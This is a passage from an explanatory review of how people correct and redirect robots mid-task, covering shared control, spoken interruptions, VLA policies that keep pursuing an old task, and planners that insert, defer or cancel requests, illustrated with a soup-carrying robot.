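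Steering can also correct the model when it misunderstands an instruction. The unaided model always took the wrong block when told to pick up the green cube or the long blue block. With steering, it succeeded every time, and the user supplied less than a quarter of the tokens.

Seven people then steered the robot through two household tasks, with four tokens for each key press. In the first, the robot had to put a toy banana in a drawer and close the drawer. Success rose from 10.0% to 72.5%, and the median time fell from 74 seconds to 42. In the second, it had to swap two sponges between plates, using a third plate to hold one temporarily. The score, which measures progress through the three moves, rose from 16.7% to 93.8%. The robot never completed the swap unaided. It has no memory of earlier steps, so the users kept track of them.

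Chan and Kao observed that the robot closed the drawer gently, although a key press specified only a direction and a fixed speed. They think the same key presses would have slammed the drawer under purely manual control. They did not test manual control or ordinary blending, so the experiment shows that steering this robot works better than leaving it alone, but not that tokens are the best way to steer it.

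In the soup example, this method would let the owner press "left" and rely on the model to keep the pot upright. It is less certain that the robot would stay on the left, because a model without memory has no record of the key press once the chunk is over. It continues left only if the view from its new position makes that the natural route. The method is also fairly slow, because the model produces its tokens in sequence, and it does not apply to VLAs that generate movements without tokens. Chan and Kao have not yet combined it with computing the next chunk while the robot is moving.

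### Helping the robot guess the goal

People with severe motor impairments often steer robot arms with simple controls, such as a few switches in a headrest. These controls move the arm in only one or two directions at a time, so the person has to switch modes to move it in the others. This gives the robot little information about what the person wants, and some modes give less than others. If the pot could go in either of two spots, one on the left and one on the right, steering sideways shows which one the person wants, while steering straight ahead is equally consistent with both.

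Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, built an arm that can choose the most informative mode. It simulates a short movement in each direction and predicts how its beliefs about the goals would change. Part of the score for a direction is

highest probability × gap between the top two × sum of the gaps between all pairs

If moving ahead leaves the two spots at 50% each, the gaps between them are zero, so the score is too. If moving sideways would make them 80% and 20%, the score is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.29, so the robot picks the sideways mode. The full score also counts how fast the probabilities would diverge over a longer movement.

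Eight people tried the arm with a joystick and with a head-operated switch array. In some trials they could press a button to have the robot choose the mode, and the robot blended its own steering with theirs throughout. When this help was available, they needed significantly fewer button presses with the head array. With the joystick they changed modes by hand less often, but the presses used to ask for help cancelled the gain. They did not finish any faster. They completed 92.5% of the trials with the help button and 97.9% of those without it.

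Participants often asked the robot to choose a mode and then did not use it, sometimes switching to another immediately without giving a single command. Gopinath and Argall suggest that people did not understand how their steering helped the robot. The rules of the study may also have contributed, because participants had to ask at least once in every trial, even if they didn't need to. The robot also took 2 to 2.5 seconds to choose a mode, so some participants may have chosen one themselves by then. A soup robot that kept walking would cover more than half a metre in that time.

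Even so, participants overwhelmingly preferred having the button, although only half called the arrangement user-friendly.

With five possible goals, the arm's share of control, *a*, began to rise when the leading goal's probability reached 24% and hit its maximum of 0.7 at 28%. The robot could therefore have most of the control even when its best guess was probably wrong. That may be tolerable for a slow arm reaching for objects on a table, where the user can steer away, but it would be reckless for a robot carrying a pot of soup.

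Designers also have to decide what happens when the person stops steering. In Gopinath and Argall's system, the robot gradually returns to treating all goals as equally likely, which brings *a* back to zero. Neither the person nor the robot is then giving a command, so the arm stops. A soup robot with this rule would stop partway across the kitchen whenever its owner let go of the joystick.

### Who is in charge

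Critics of blending can point to the students who did not realise that the robot had taken over. Matsumoto and Riek (2022) argue in *Shared Control in Human Robot Teaming* that people sharing control need to understand what the robot is deciding and why, and how to change it. A single blended movement conveys none of this, so someone who sees the pot drift to the right may not know whether they steered badly, the robot overruled them or the two commands partly cancelled. They then cannot tell whether to push harder, let go or press the stop button.

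The car survey suggests that people also misunderstand automation that switches off at every touch, and in a more dangerous direction, although that design looks clearer because one party has control at any moment. A driver may steer round a trailer and let go, believing that the car is still centring itself, when nobody is steering it. Owners of cooperative systems mostly understood how their cars behaved, apparently because people expect cooperation. In the kitchen, switching off would also leave the owner with the whole job of walking and balancing several litres of soup, and people can take many seconds to resume control of a machine.

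Keeping the automation on is therefore better for the soup robot, if the robot's share of control drops quickly when the person opposes it. Smith and colleagues' rule does this in a fifth of a second. The robot should also signal the change, for example with a short tone or a vibration in the joystick.

Designers can avoid much of the confusion by giving the person and the robot control of different parts of the movement, where possible, instead of averaging their inputs. Dragan and Srinivasa mention an earlier system in which the robot had full control of a cylinder's angle while the person guided it into a socket. The owner of the soup robot could likewise have full control of the pot's direction, with *a* at 0, and the robot full control of its tilt, with *a* at 1. Any turn would then come from the owner and any tilt from the robot. The robot would still need to override the owner's steering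 near the child, and it should say so when it does.

It is hard to predict how much control people would want under such an arrangement. Matsumoto and Riek compare two studies of robots that feed people. Participants preferred the less autonomous robot in one study and the more autonomous robot in the other. Several other studies found that people did not prefer the more autonomous mode even when it was safer or took less effort. An owner might reasonably want to steer the robot while it handles the soup one evening and let it work alone the next.

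## Correcting a robot by speech during a movement

People who cannot reach a robot or its controls, or whose hands are full, can correct it by speaking. Suppose the soup robot is halfway to the table when its owner says "no, put it on the counter". The robot has to pick those words out of the dinner conversation, recognise them as an instruction, work out which movement to make and replace the one it is already making. It can fail at any of these stages, and sometimes it recognises the words correctly but still does not replace the movement.

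### Earlier systems

Early robots that took spoken corrections let people change the list of tasks rather than the movement. *ExpressMM* (Pashangpour, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes CoBot, a service robot that people interrupted by stopping it and starting to talk. They could then ask what it was doing, cancel the task or add a new one. *No, to the Right* (2023) describes a robot arm that accepted corrections such as "Tilt down a little bit!" at any point while it worked. But the arm relied on shared control, so a person had to help steer it every time.

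In *Hi Robot*, Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025) let users give spoken corrections to a robot running a VLA. A planner listens to the user and passes short commands, such as "pick up one slice of bread", to the VLA. When a user said "that's not trash" as the robot cleared a table, it put the bowl back down. The same VLA without a planner did not react to such remarks. To train the planner, the team had another AI model look at recordings of the robot at work and invent remarks a user might have made. A planner trained without these invented remarks ignored corrections.

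When a human expert replaced the planner, the VLA carried out the commands almost flawlessly, so Shi and colleagues blamed most failures on the planner's reasoning. But the VLA had learned from pieces of movement that mostly lasted one to three seconds. It is harder for a robot to abandon a longer movement halfway through when told to, and later studies have found that many policies fail to do so.

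### Hearing the correction over other talk

Most voice systems in use take turns with the speaker. *DuplexSLA* (2026) describes the usual chain, in which one component detects speech, another transcribes it, a language model composes a reply and a fourth speaks it. If the system acts only after it has finished talking, the action comes a full turn late. A full-duplex system keeps listening while it speaks or acts. The DuplexSLA model, for example, processes sound in 160-millisecond pieces and can issue an action command alongside any of them.

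A robot that listens all the time also hears a lot that isn't meant for it. *DuplexAct* (2026), a test of speech models, distinguishes direct interruptions, which should make the model stop talking, from background talk and remarks to somebody else, which should not. At the dinner table, "not yet!" could be an order to the robot or a warning to a child reaching for the bread.

*PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five real-time AI services on 1,507 recorded or computer-generated sessions, based on the work of robots in places such as shops, restaurants and reception areas. In 130 sessions, the service had to identify who was speaking and to whom. Another 395 tested conversation, including interruptions and pauses. The table shows the results most relevant to spoken correction. The team tested Qwen Omni and GPT Realtime in several settings, and the table gives their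 results for the setting that detects the end of a turn from silence.

| Service | Identified the speaker | Identified who was being addressed | Answered requests aloud in time | Signalled that a user had interrupted | Responded when nobody had asked anything | Median wait for the first sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Omni | 75% | 38% | 72% | 35% | 71% | 1.3 s |
| Doubao | 69% | 40% | 57% | 83% | 38% | 1.4 s |
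| Gemini Live | 71% | 70% | 41% | 67% | 33% | 1.0 s |
| GPT Realtime | 81% | 38% | 28% | 89% | 72% | 3.8 s |
| MOSS | 81% | 82% | 57% | 73% | 30% | 1.5 s |

No service was good at everything. Qwen Omni answered the most requests but also responded to 71% of the remarks that needed no answer. Some of those responses may have been harmless, since a brief "mm-hm" counted as a response. GPT Realtime and MOSS were equally good at identifying the speaker, but MOSS was more than twice as good at telling whom the speaker was addressing.

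If only the owner may redirect the soup, a robot that relied on these services to recognise its owner would mistake the speaker in about a fifth to a third of cases. The services were even worse at transcription. In the recordings with several people, wrong, missing or extra characters amounted to between 54% and 82% of the length of what people had said. A robot working from such a transcript could easily miss the "not" in "not there". Filtering out noise reduced transcription errors for three of the five services, but it made all five slightly or considerably worse at identifying the speaker.

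The delays are also long for a moving robot. The services took a median of 0.7 to 1.4 seconds after a request ended just to signal that they had begun to respond. At 0.25 m/s, the soup robot would travel roughly 20 to 35 centimetres in that time. The half second that the soup robot's timing budget allows for interpreting "stop, not that way" therefore looks optimistic.

The benchmark played recordings to the services, and no robot moved. A signal that a user has interrupted does not prove that the service stopped talking, let alone that a robot would have stopped walking. Feng and colleagues plan to measure both on physical robots.

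### Interruption or agreement

People who talk over a robot may be agreeing with it or asking a question out of curiosity, and do not always want it to change what it is doing. In *Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots*, Cao, Moon and colleagues (2025) analysed how speakers handled 246 interruptions in videos of human discussions, talk shows and press briefings. Speakers nearly always carried on when the listener agreed with them, and usually did when the listener made a helpful suggestion. About half of the interruptions were disruptive, meaning that the listener wanted to disagree, change the subject or take over, and speakers gave way to about half of these.

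The team then built a talking robot that followed similar rules and used a language model to classify each interruption. The last column of the table has a remark of the same kind for the soup robot.

| Purpose of the interruption | What the talking robot did | Similar remark to the soup robot |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Carried on, with a nod and a word of thanks or assent if the remark was longer than two words | "Yes, on the table" |
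| Assistance | Acknowledged it and carried on | "There's a mat by the window" |
| Clarification | Answered, then resumed | "Is that the tomato soup?" |
| Disruption | Gave way, or in its first five seconds of speaking asked to finish, summed up and then gave way | "No, the counter" |

If someone said the robot's name or "stop", the robot skipped the classification and gave way at once. It also ignored overlaps in its last two seconds of speech, since people often start their turn a little early.

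Twenty-one people aged 18 to 30 chose survival equipment with the robot under a time limit and debated the death penalty with it. The robot sometimes talked for a minute to provoke interruptions. It handled 104 of 111 interruptions successfully. The classifier was right in 44 of the 55 cases that reached it, and some of its mistakes were harmless. Speech recognition missed the robot's name or "stop" in four of the 47 interruptions that contained them.

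Mistakes did these participants very little harm. In four cases the robot wrongly kept talking, the person tried again, and the second attempt worked. One of those second attempts came five seconds later, by which time the soup robot would have walked another 1.25 metres. Its designer should therefore treat mistaking an objection for agreement as the worse error, because the robot may carry the soup into somebody, whereas slowing down because it mistook "yes, on the table" for an objection delays the soup by only a few seconds.

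Three participants wanted the robot to give way whenever they spoke, and one said they thought of it as a tool. That expectation seems even more reasonable for a machine carrying near-boiling liquid. The talking robot said "Let me finish my thought" to a participant who interrupted early. The same reply would alarm a guest who wanted the pot kept away.

### Listening and speaking while acting

A robot that is busy computing its movements may have no capacity left to process speech. *VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by running two copies of the same model on a humanoid. One copy carries out the current task while the other listens. The listening copy begins each output with a marker that specifies how the rest of the software should respond, such as with a spoken reply, a physical action or an immediate stop.

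If somebody asks a question, the listening copy answers while the robot keeps working. If somebody gives the robot a new task, the listening copy halts the other copy and takes over. If somebody says "stop", the listening copy breaks the loop that sends movements to the motors. The team trained the model to stop by inserting "Stop!" at random points in recordings of tasks. In the team's test, the model never responded correctly to an emergency stop before this training and always did afterwards.

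The team tested the humanoid on picking up a can and putting a toy in a basket, and ran 30 trials of each kind of interruption. The robot stopped talking in all 30 trials when someone interrupted its speech, and stopped moving in all 30 emergency stops. It switched tasks in 28 of 30 trials. In the two failures, the model treated the new instruction as conversation and answered it without changing what the robot was doing. This is confusing because a person who hears a sensible reply may assume that the robot is about to comply.

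Spoken replies during a task averaged 2.26 seconds over ten tests, long enough for the soup robot to walk 57 centimetres. Liu and colleagues did not time the stops. Even with thirty successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%, which is far too high for a safety function. The second copy of the model also needs extra computing power.

When the robot switches tasks, it first reverses its recorded movements until it is back in its starting pose. The soup robot could therefore have to back all the way to the stove before heading for the counter.

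*End-to-end Listen, Look, Speak and Act* (2025) describes a single model that can distinguish a question from a command during a movement. It answers a question while it keeps working, but when a command interrupts the task, it announces that it has cancelled the action and stops. The model handles time in one-second blocks, which its developers think made the timing easier to learn than the 0.16-second blocks of a speech-only system. The soup robot would walk 25 centimetres in one second and 4 centimetres in 0.16 seconds.

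### From words to a new plan

After recognising a command, the robot has to connect the words to the objects and people around it. In another part of Feng and colleagues' benchmark, the services had to find an object from a description such as "the upright box on the left". All five drew a valid box on the image in at least 97% of cases, but the box was in the right place in only 3% of cases for the worst service and 81% for the best. If the owner says "put it next to the blue bowl", a robot using the worst service would probably head for the wrong place without hesitating.

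A correction may also apply to only part of a request. In one of the benchmark's examples, a customer orders a toy and a cola for herself and the same for a friend, and the friend then turns down her toy. The robot should remove only the friend's toy from the order. On tasks like this, the services' summaries of the final orders scored between 1.5 and 1.9 out of 3. Similarly, if a diner says "none for me", the robot should cancel only that person's bowl of soup and still deliver the rest.

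In Pashangpour and colleagues' system, a new spoken instruction makes the planner replace the rest of its old sequence of actions with a new one. A VLA still has to turn the new plan into movement. If the VLA is partway through an action chunk, the software can discard the rest and have the model generate a new chunk. The right replacement depends on what the robot is touching, because a robot that has already gripped the pot has to put it down somewhere, while one with empty hands can just turn away. *SwitchVLA* (2025) therefore gives its model the state of contact as an input, along with the camera images and the instruction.

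### Why a robot carries on with the old task

Discarding the old chunk is often not enough, because the new one may continue the same movement. *ReSteer* (2026) gives the example of a robot that is moving to close an oven when somebody tells it to put a bowl in the sink. The robot may keep heading for the oven, although it can do both tasks when it starts them separately.

*DERAIL* (2026) measured how common this is. It tested three VLAs and two related models that learn to predict how a scene will change. In the first set of tests, a simulated arm could do ten tasks on the same tabletop, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet or turning on a stove. It began one task and received the instruction for another after 10, 15, 20 or 25 control steps (about 0.5 to 1.25 seconds). The researchers discarded the rest of the old chunk and cleared any memory of the old instruction. They covered all 90 ordered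 pairs of tasks and counted a run as a success only if the arm completed the new task.

The VLA π0.5 completed the new task in 90.0% of runs when the change came after 10 steps. Its success rate fell to 73.3% when the change came after 15 steps, 52.2% after 20 and 34.4% after 25. The other four models also got worse as the change came later, and their success rates ranged from 12.2% to 58.9% when it came after 25 steps.

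In the second set of tests, the table held three coloured blocks and a button. The arm started from a saved position partway towards one of them and received only an instruction to go to another. π0.5 succeeded in 23.3% of runs from early positions, 5.8% from middle ones and 0.8% from late ones. The failures cannot have come from memory of the old instruction, because the model never received one. The only trace of the old task was the arm's position, which was part of the model's input.

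*DERAIL* attributes the failures to the demonstrations these models learn from. In nearly every recording, a gripper that is close to a red block goes on to pick it up, so the model learns to finish whatever its cameras show it starting. The paper calls this "trajectory hijacking". Sometimes the arm only drifts the wrong way, but it can also complete the wrong task. In a version of the second set of tests in which the instruction changed during the run, an older VLA, π0, completed the wrong task in 31% of its failures when the change came latest.

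### The "remain still" tests

Several further experiments support this explanation. In one, the researchers replaced every instruction in a standard set of simulated tasks with "remain still". A VLA called OpenVLA-OFT nevertheless completed the original task in 60.3% of runs, and π0.5 did so in 55.6%. When the researchers restored the instructions but replaced the camera images with a plain colour, no model succeeded in more than 1.9% of runs. The "remain still" averages overstate the effect somewhat, because in many scenes the image alone was enough to identify the task. Where all the tasks shared one scene, success under "remain still" was at most 12.8%.

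The models might never have learned what "remain still" means, so the researchers trained OpenVLA-OFT on 100 examples of an arm staying still in response to those words, mixed with examples of ordinary tasks. They then gave the instruction partway through a task in 50 runs. During the next second or so, the arm's hand travelled 7.9 centimetres on average. After about five seconds, it was 23 centimetres from where it had been when the instruction came, and in every run it was at least 10 centimetres away.

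The researchers also tested which part of the camera images led the arm to ignore a new instruction. Partway through the approach to a bowl, they changed the instruction to "remain still", but the arm lifted the bowl from all 20 starting layouts. With everything except the robot and the bowl blanked out of the images, it still lifted the bowl in 17. It never lifted the bowl when they hid the robot from the outside camera and froze the wrist camera's picture. The sight of the gripper near the bowl therefore seems to matter more than the rest of the scene.

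When π0.5 receives a new instruction late in a movement, the instruction seems to register in the part of the model that processes language but have little influence on the part that generates movement. Researchers gave the model four different instructions early in an approach to a wine bottle, and again close to it. Close to the bottle, the four were still about 95% as distinct in the language part as they had been earlier, but less than 20% as distinct in the movement part. This close analysis covers only a few situations, but it fits the robot's behaviour, as the new instructions hardly affected the arm.

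This also helps to explain why the VITA-E humanoid stopped every time. Its software stops sending movement commands, so the policy doesn't have to have learned to stay still. A soup robot should treat "stop" the same way. "Not there, on the counter" is harder because the robot still needs the policy to keep moving. If its hands are already lowering the pot towards the table, its cameras show a view that almost always led to the pot being put on the table in training, so the policy may put it there anyway.

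### Steering away from the old task

Retraining can help a robot respond to new instructions during a movement. *ReSteer* finds the states in which a policy responds poorly to such instructions, generates movements that lead from those states to other tasks, and trains the policy on these movements. This improved the response by 11% across 18,000 simulated runs.

*DERAIL* proposes a remedy that needs no training. Even when the new instruction barely changes the robot's movement, it usually changes it in the right direction, so the software can exaggerate the difference. In the simplest version, it asks the policy what it would do under the new instruction and what it would do under the old one, and then calculates

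corrected movement = new movement + *w* × (new movement − old movement)

where *w* sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the owner redirects the soup robot from the table, straight ahead, to the counter on its left. Under the old instruction the policy would move forward at 0.25 m/s. Under the new one it moves forward at 0.20 m/s and left at 0.05 m/s, which is only 14 degrees off the old course. With *w* at 0.6, the corrected movement is 0.17 m/s forward and 0.08 m/s to the left, or 25 degrees off. The software repeats this each time the policy computes a new chunk, so the robot keeps turning away from the table.

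The old task is not always the one that interferes. An arm that started out for a bowl may be just as close to the usual path for a block of cream cheese. The full method therefore compares the position of the robot's hand with recorded paths for every task in the scene and steers away from each one that passes nearby:

corrected movement = new movement + λ × sum over nearby tasks of ((new movement − that task's movement) ÷ distance to that task's path)

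The constant λ sets the overall strength of the correction. With λ at 0.03, the value used with π0, a task whose path is 10 centimetres away gets a weight of 0.3. A task whose path is 5 centimetres away gets 0.6, the maximum allowed in the simulations. The correction does not change how the gripper opens and closes.

The table shows the effect on π0.5 in the second set of tests, with the blocks and the button.

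| Starting position | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the old movement | 23.3% | 77.1% |
| Middle | 5.8% | 54.6% |
| Late | 0.8% | 14.2% |

The method helped all five models in both sets of tests. With π0 in the middle positions, the simple version raised the success rate from 6.7% to 35.4%, and the full version to 45.4%. On a real arm that had to switch between a red and a blue block, successes rose from 22 to 52 out of 80. Computing each new chunk took about one and a half times as long.

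After training on successful runs that used the correction, π0.5 succeeded in 57.1% of runs from the early positions without any correction, compared with 32.5% after training on the same number of its ordinary successes.

These are large improvements, but a robot that fails to redirect itself in six of seven late attempts is still too unreliable to carry soup. The full method also needs a list of the tasks that might interfere and recorded paths for each, which may not be available outside a laboratory, such as in a family kitchen. Because the correction exaggerates a turn, a robot carrying soup would also need a limit on its acceleration to avoid spilling it.

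### What one sentence can fix

A spoken correction may concern how the robot moves rather than where it is going. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on 74 instructions new to both models, and found the same four types of failure in each.

| Type of failure | Example | Share of failing instructions (OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5) |
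|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the task | Takes the bowl in the middle of the image instead of the one in the middle of the row | 47%, 50% |
| Picked the wrong object | Takes a can when told to take the milk | 25%, 22% |
| Misjudged the movement | Reaches the right drawer but gets stuck at it | 23%, 22% |
| Abandoned the plan | Does the first step and not the second | 5%, 7% |

Their system, CorrectVLA, tries to fix only misjudged movements. A person watches one failure and writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts it into a direction, a size and a period of time, and the robot then adds a small push of its own to the policy's movement:

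corrected movement = policy's movement + *s* × ramp(*t*)

The ramp rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 within the stated period. The value of *s* depends on the wording. "Slightly" gives 0.3 to 0.5 of the largest step the controller allows, "more" gives 0.5 to 0.8, and "much" gives 0.8 to 1. When the period ends, the policy finishes the task by itself.

In tests with a real arm, the team moved the robot's base so that its grasps missed. With familiar objects, giving one sentence of correction for each failing run of ten trials raised success from 10 of 30 to 30 of 30 in each of two conditions. With a new object, success rose from 2 of 30 to 24 of 30. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes failed in all 30 trials with or without a correction, because the policy stopped following the plan and a small push could not get it back on track.

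In simulation, where every kind of failure counted, human corrections recovered 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on new ones. An AI model that watched the same videos and wrote the same kind of correction recovered none. Kwon and colleagues conclude that people contribute a sense of how far the robot missed and when, though the model was small and simply prompted. They wrote all the human corrections themselves, so ordinary users might do worse.

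A spoken correction can spoil an attempt that would have succeeded without it. When the team applied a correction to all 50 attempts at putting a mug in a microwave, it rescued five of the nine failures but ruined eight of the 41 successes. In simulation, they therefore used corrections only after a failure. On the real arm, they used them in every trial because the arm failed in much the same way each time.

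CorrectVLA does not show that people can correct a movement as it happens. Its written corrections came after a failure and took 40 to 80 seconds to write, while the soup robot's whole walk takes 16 seconds. The limits on what it can correct also come partly from its method. Adding a push to the robot's movement cannot express "the other bowl", but a planner like Hi Robot's can act on those words if the lower-level policy then changes the movement.

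### Choosing speech or something else

Speech is the natural way to change a robot's goal. An owner can say that the soup should go to the counter because the table is covered in homework, but can't explain that with a push, and would have to steer the robot there with a joystick. It is best to speak before the robot has gone far towards the table, because every model in *DERAIL* changed course more reliably early in a movement. Speech also suits rough adjustments, such as "lower" or "slower", especially when they can stay in force for the rest of the walk, as spoken limits do.

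Speech suits fine adjustments less well. To turn the pot's handle 3 centimetres away from the child, the owner would have to say "left a bit", watch, and then say "a bit more" or "too far". With a delay of a second or two each time, a few rounds could take as long as the walk. Someone within reach could make the adjustment by hand in one movement.

Speech is also too slow for emergencies. The timing budget allows a guest 1.2 seconds to notice and speak, and the tested services took another 0.7 to 1.4 seconds to begin responding. The robot therefore walks about 50 to 65 centimetres before it starts to change its movement. A small program that listens only for "stop" could react sooner, but it would still miss some calls, as Cao and colleagues' robot did. The owner needs a hardware stop that doesn't depend on speech.

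Slowing down at the first sound of a voice would shorten that distance. At 0.1 m/s, the robot would cover 7 to 14 centimetres while it interpreted the words, and it could speed up again if they turned out to be about the bread.

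## When a change takes effect and what happens to the unfinished task

A robot that has understood a correction still has to decide when to act on it and what to do about the unfinished task. It can comply immediately, after the current step, or at the next safe point, which is a moment when a person can interrupt the task without causing damage. If the owner says "no, put it on the counter", the best moment to comply depends on what the soup robot is doing.

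| What the robot is doing | When it should comply |
|---|---|
| Walking to the stove with empty hands | Now |
| Lifting the pot | At the next safe point, when the pot is level in both hands or back on the burner |
| Carrying the pot | Now, by slowing down and turning gently |
| Fitting the lid on the pot | After this step, which takes two seconds |

The robot also has to fit the new instruction in with the old ones. It can interrupt the current job, merge the new one with it, queue the new one behind it, or ask what the person meant.

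| Response | Remark | What happens to the soup |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt | "The smoke alarm's going off upstairs, go and check!" | The robot puts the pot down and comes back for it later |
| Merge | "Turn off the burner while you're at the stove" | The robot does this during a visit it was making anyway |
| Queue | "Close the bathroom window too" | The soup comes first |
| Ask | "Bring the other one as well" | The delivery continues slowly while the robot asks which one |

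Even when a user interrupts it, a robot may need a few seconds to reach a safe point before it stops. Some robots have been able to interrupt or defer tasks for years. Pashangpour and colleagues note that users of the CoBot service robot had to choose whether to insert a new task immediately or schedule it after the current one.

### Fitting a new request into the plan

Zhang, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *CIRRA*, built a planner that makes the choice for a household robot. Many planners based on language models rewrite the rest of the plan when a new request arrives, and may drop or reorder unrelated steps. CIRRA keeps the old steps in their original order and only inserts new ones.

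Each step in the robot's plan lists a skill, an object, a place and a status (pending, active or done). Each step is also labelled "immediate", "safe point" or "uninterruptible". The robot can break off an "immediate" step at any time, but it must continue a "safe point" step until the next safe point and must finish an "uninterruptible" step.

Suppose the soup robot is walking to the stove, where it will lift the pot and carry it to the table, and the owner says "turn off the burner too". CIRRA would handle the request as follows:

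1. A language model checks that the request matches one of the robot's skills and makes clear where to use it. "Turn off the lamp" would fail this check in a house with several lamps, so the robot would ask which one and offer a few answers.
2. The model breaks the request into steps. Here there is only one, at the stove.
3. The label on the current step sets the earliest moment at which the plan can change. Walking is "immediate", so the plan can change at once.
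4. Ordinary software searches the rest of the plan for the next visit to the stove. If that visit already includes turning off the burner, the software adds nothing.
5. The software lists every position for the new step within the visit, which here means before or after lifting the pot.
6. The language model judges whether the new step conflicts with the visit in any order. If it does, the software looks for a later visit to the same place. If not, the model scores each position and the highest score wins. Turning off the burner before the lift should score higher, because afterwards the robot has its hands full.

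If the robot had already left the stove for good, the request would go into the queue. In an emergency, or when ordered to do something first, the robot skips the search and interrupts its plan.

These rules can add steps but not remove them, and the tests included no requests to cancel or change what the robot was doing, such as "Put it on the counter instead." Given that request, a robot that followed the rules exactly could deliver the soup to the table and then move it to the counter.

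### How well the planner worked

Zhang and colleagues tested CIRRA on 120 written episodes set in an eight-room home. Each episode is a snapshot of the moment a request arrives. The right response was to queue in 47 episodes, merge in 40, ask in 21 and interrupt in 12. Many episodes came in similarly worded pairs, with one request about the room the robot was working in and the other about a different room.

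CIRRA chose the right response in 74.2% of episodes. The best replanning method was Reflexion, in which a language model drafts a plan, criticises it and revises it once. It scored 44.2%, only slightly better than the 39.2% that queueing every request would score. Part of the gap between CIRRA and the replanning methods comes from the scoring, because methods that output a plain list of steps could not express some merges, and these were counted as queueing. A language model that picked one of the four responses without making a plan scored 59.2%.

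Of CIRRA's 31 errors, 28 came from misinterpreted requests. The small model it used turned only 43 of the 120 requests into exactly the right steps, and CIRRA responded correctly to 93.0% of those. In the other three errors, the model wrongly reported a conflict. CIRRA's score rose to 91.6% with a model four times the size, and to 100% when it was given the correct steps. The perfect score is unsurprising because the designers used the same rules to write the right answers.

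The larger model also scored 87.5% when it picked a response directly, so CIRRA's rules add little to that choice once the language model is good enough. The rules are more useful for protecting the existing plan. CIRRA cannot drop or reorder pending steps, whereas one replanning method did so in 84 of the 120 episodes. A robot using such a method might, for example, forget to put the pot down because somebody mentioned the burner.

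When a merge was the right response, the judge in step 6 raised the share of episodes that ended in a fully correct schedule from 47.5% to 75%. But it also rejected sensible requests to carry several things on one trip, which cut the score for fetching tasks from 75% to 45%.

The team then ran 125 trials with a humanoid that walked between two tables and used eight skills, such as stacking cubes and putting a block in a drawer. They excluded trials in which the robot failed to grasp an object. New requests arrived at various points in the work. CIRRA interrupted the current step at the correct moment every time, while the replanning methods did so in at most 51.6% of trials on average. However, the labels defined the correct moment, and the other methods did not use them. The result therefore confirms that CIRRA follows its labels without testing whether the labels are right. CIRRA produced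 a fully correct schedule in 95.6% of trials, compared with 63.6% for the strongest of the other methods.

### Cancelling a movement and resuming it

A person who says "not yet" wants the robot to stop, wait and remember the job. *HODAgent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software for humanoids that does this. When somebody interrupts a walk, the software cancels the movement, confirms that the robot has stopped and keeps the destination in memory as unfinished. The robot sets off again only when someone asks it to, as it would after an emergency stop.

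In one simulated episode, a visitor asked the robot to lead the way to a sofa and then to an entrance. During the second walk, the visitor told it to stop and wait. HODAgent stopped and waited. ReAct, a simpler system that used the same language model but chose each action from the latest request, observation and result, kept walking to the entrance and only then confirmed that it had stopped.

HODAgent met both the physical and the service requirements in 84.8% of 164 simulated cases with one language model and 91.5% with another. ReAct met both in 75.0% and 72.6%, respectively. Only 15 cases included an interruption, and a language model simulated the visitors, so these totals are weak evidence about how the system handles real people who interrupt.

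A physical humanoid running HODAgent passed nine of ten trials of halting and recovering its stance, but only six of ten in which someone corrected it by voice while it was moving. In one episode, it was approaching a person to wave when that person said "Stop approaching me!" The robot began another forward movement of 0.3 metres while the software was still processing the words, 1.46 seconds after the request. It then abandoned the task. The person who objected had not given the robot its orders, so a bystander successfully contested an action, but the robot came closer first. The same delay could cause a collision if a robot were carrying a pot close to a guest.

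Grid Robotics' *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a research roadmap, distinguishes between a cancellation being requested, accepted by the software and completed by the robot. It recommends that a robot confirm it has stopped in a state it can hold before it begins a conflicting action. Otherwise the soup robot could turn towards the counter while its arms were still lowering the pot towards the table. The roadmap also warns that a command may have run even if the software received no reply in time. A robot that repeated "add salt" without checking could salt the soup twice.

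Having the robot resume only when asked suits an owner who is clearing the table and doesn't know how long it will take. But the owner may get distracted and leave the robot holding a heavy pot of soup as it cools. After half a minute, the robot might put the pot on the counter and ask, "Shall I bring the soup now?"

When a robot returns to an unfinished task, the rest of its old plan may no longer work. If it left a pot on the counter to check a smoke alarm, it has to fetch the pot from the counter, not the stove. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks for robot navigation do not systematically test whether a robot can resume an unfinished task after doing another.

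### Whether the postponed task still makes sense

A postponed task can also become pointless while it waits. Khalastchi (2026), in *When "No Worries" Went Wrong*, describes an office robot called Alice, whose host asked it to tell him when a visitor arrived. The visitor came and needed no help finding the host. About 90 seconds later, while the two were talking, Alice came over and told the host that the visitor had arrived.

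Alice's software stored the action and its trigger, but not the reason for it. It also didn't check, just before speaking, whether the message was still useful. Khalastchi's advice is to "decide late enough, and remember why". A robot should record each pending task's purpose and status, along with the events that would complete it, cancel it or require the robot to ask a question. Khalastchi's own system sometimes let pending tasks expire after a set time, which risks losing one that still matters.

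Suppose the soup robot has queued a request for a ladle, and a guest fetches one in the meantime. The robot should notice this before it brings a second. But it shouldn't drop the request without telling the owner, because it can only guess why the owner asked, and the owner may want two ladles. As Khalastchi points out, the host might have wanted a formal announcement even if he had already met the visitor. The robot can ask, "You have a ladle now. Do you still want me to bring one?"

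Mistakes of this kind can be serious. Khalastchi examines a published plan in which a robot takes a detour on its way to remind someone to take their medicine. The person could take it during the delay, but the plan doesn't include a check for this before the reminder, so a forgetful person might take a second dose.

Khalastchi's account draws on engineering experience and does not measure how often pending actions go stale. But letting people defer actions will make this more common, because the longer an action waits, the more can change.

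### Undoing before redoing

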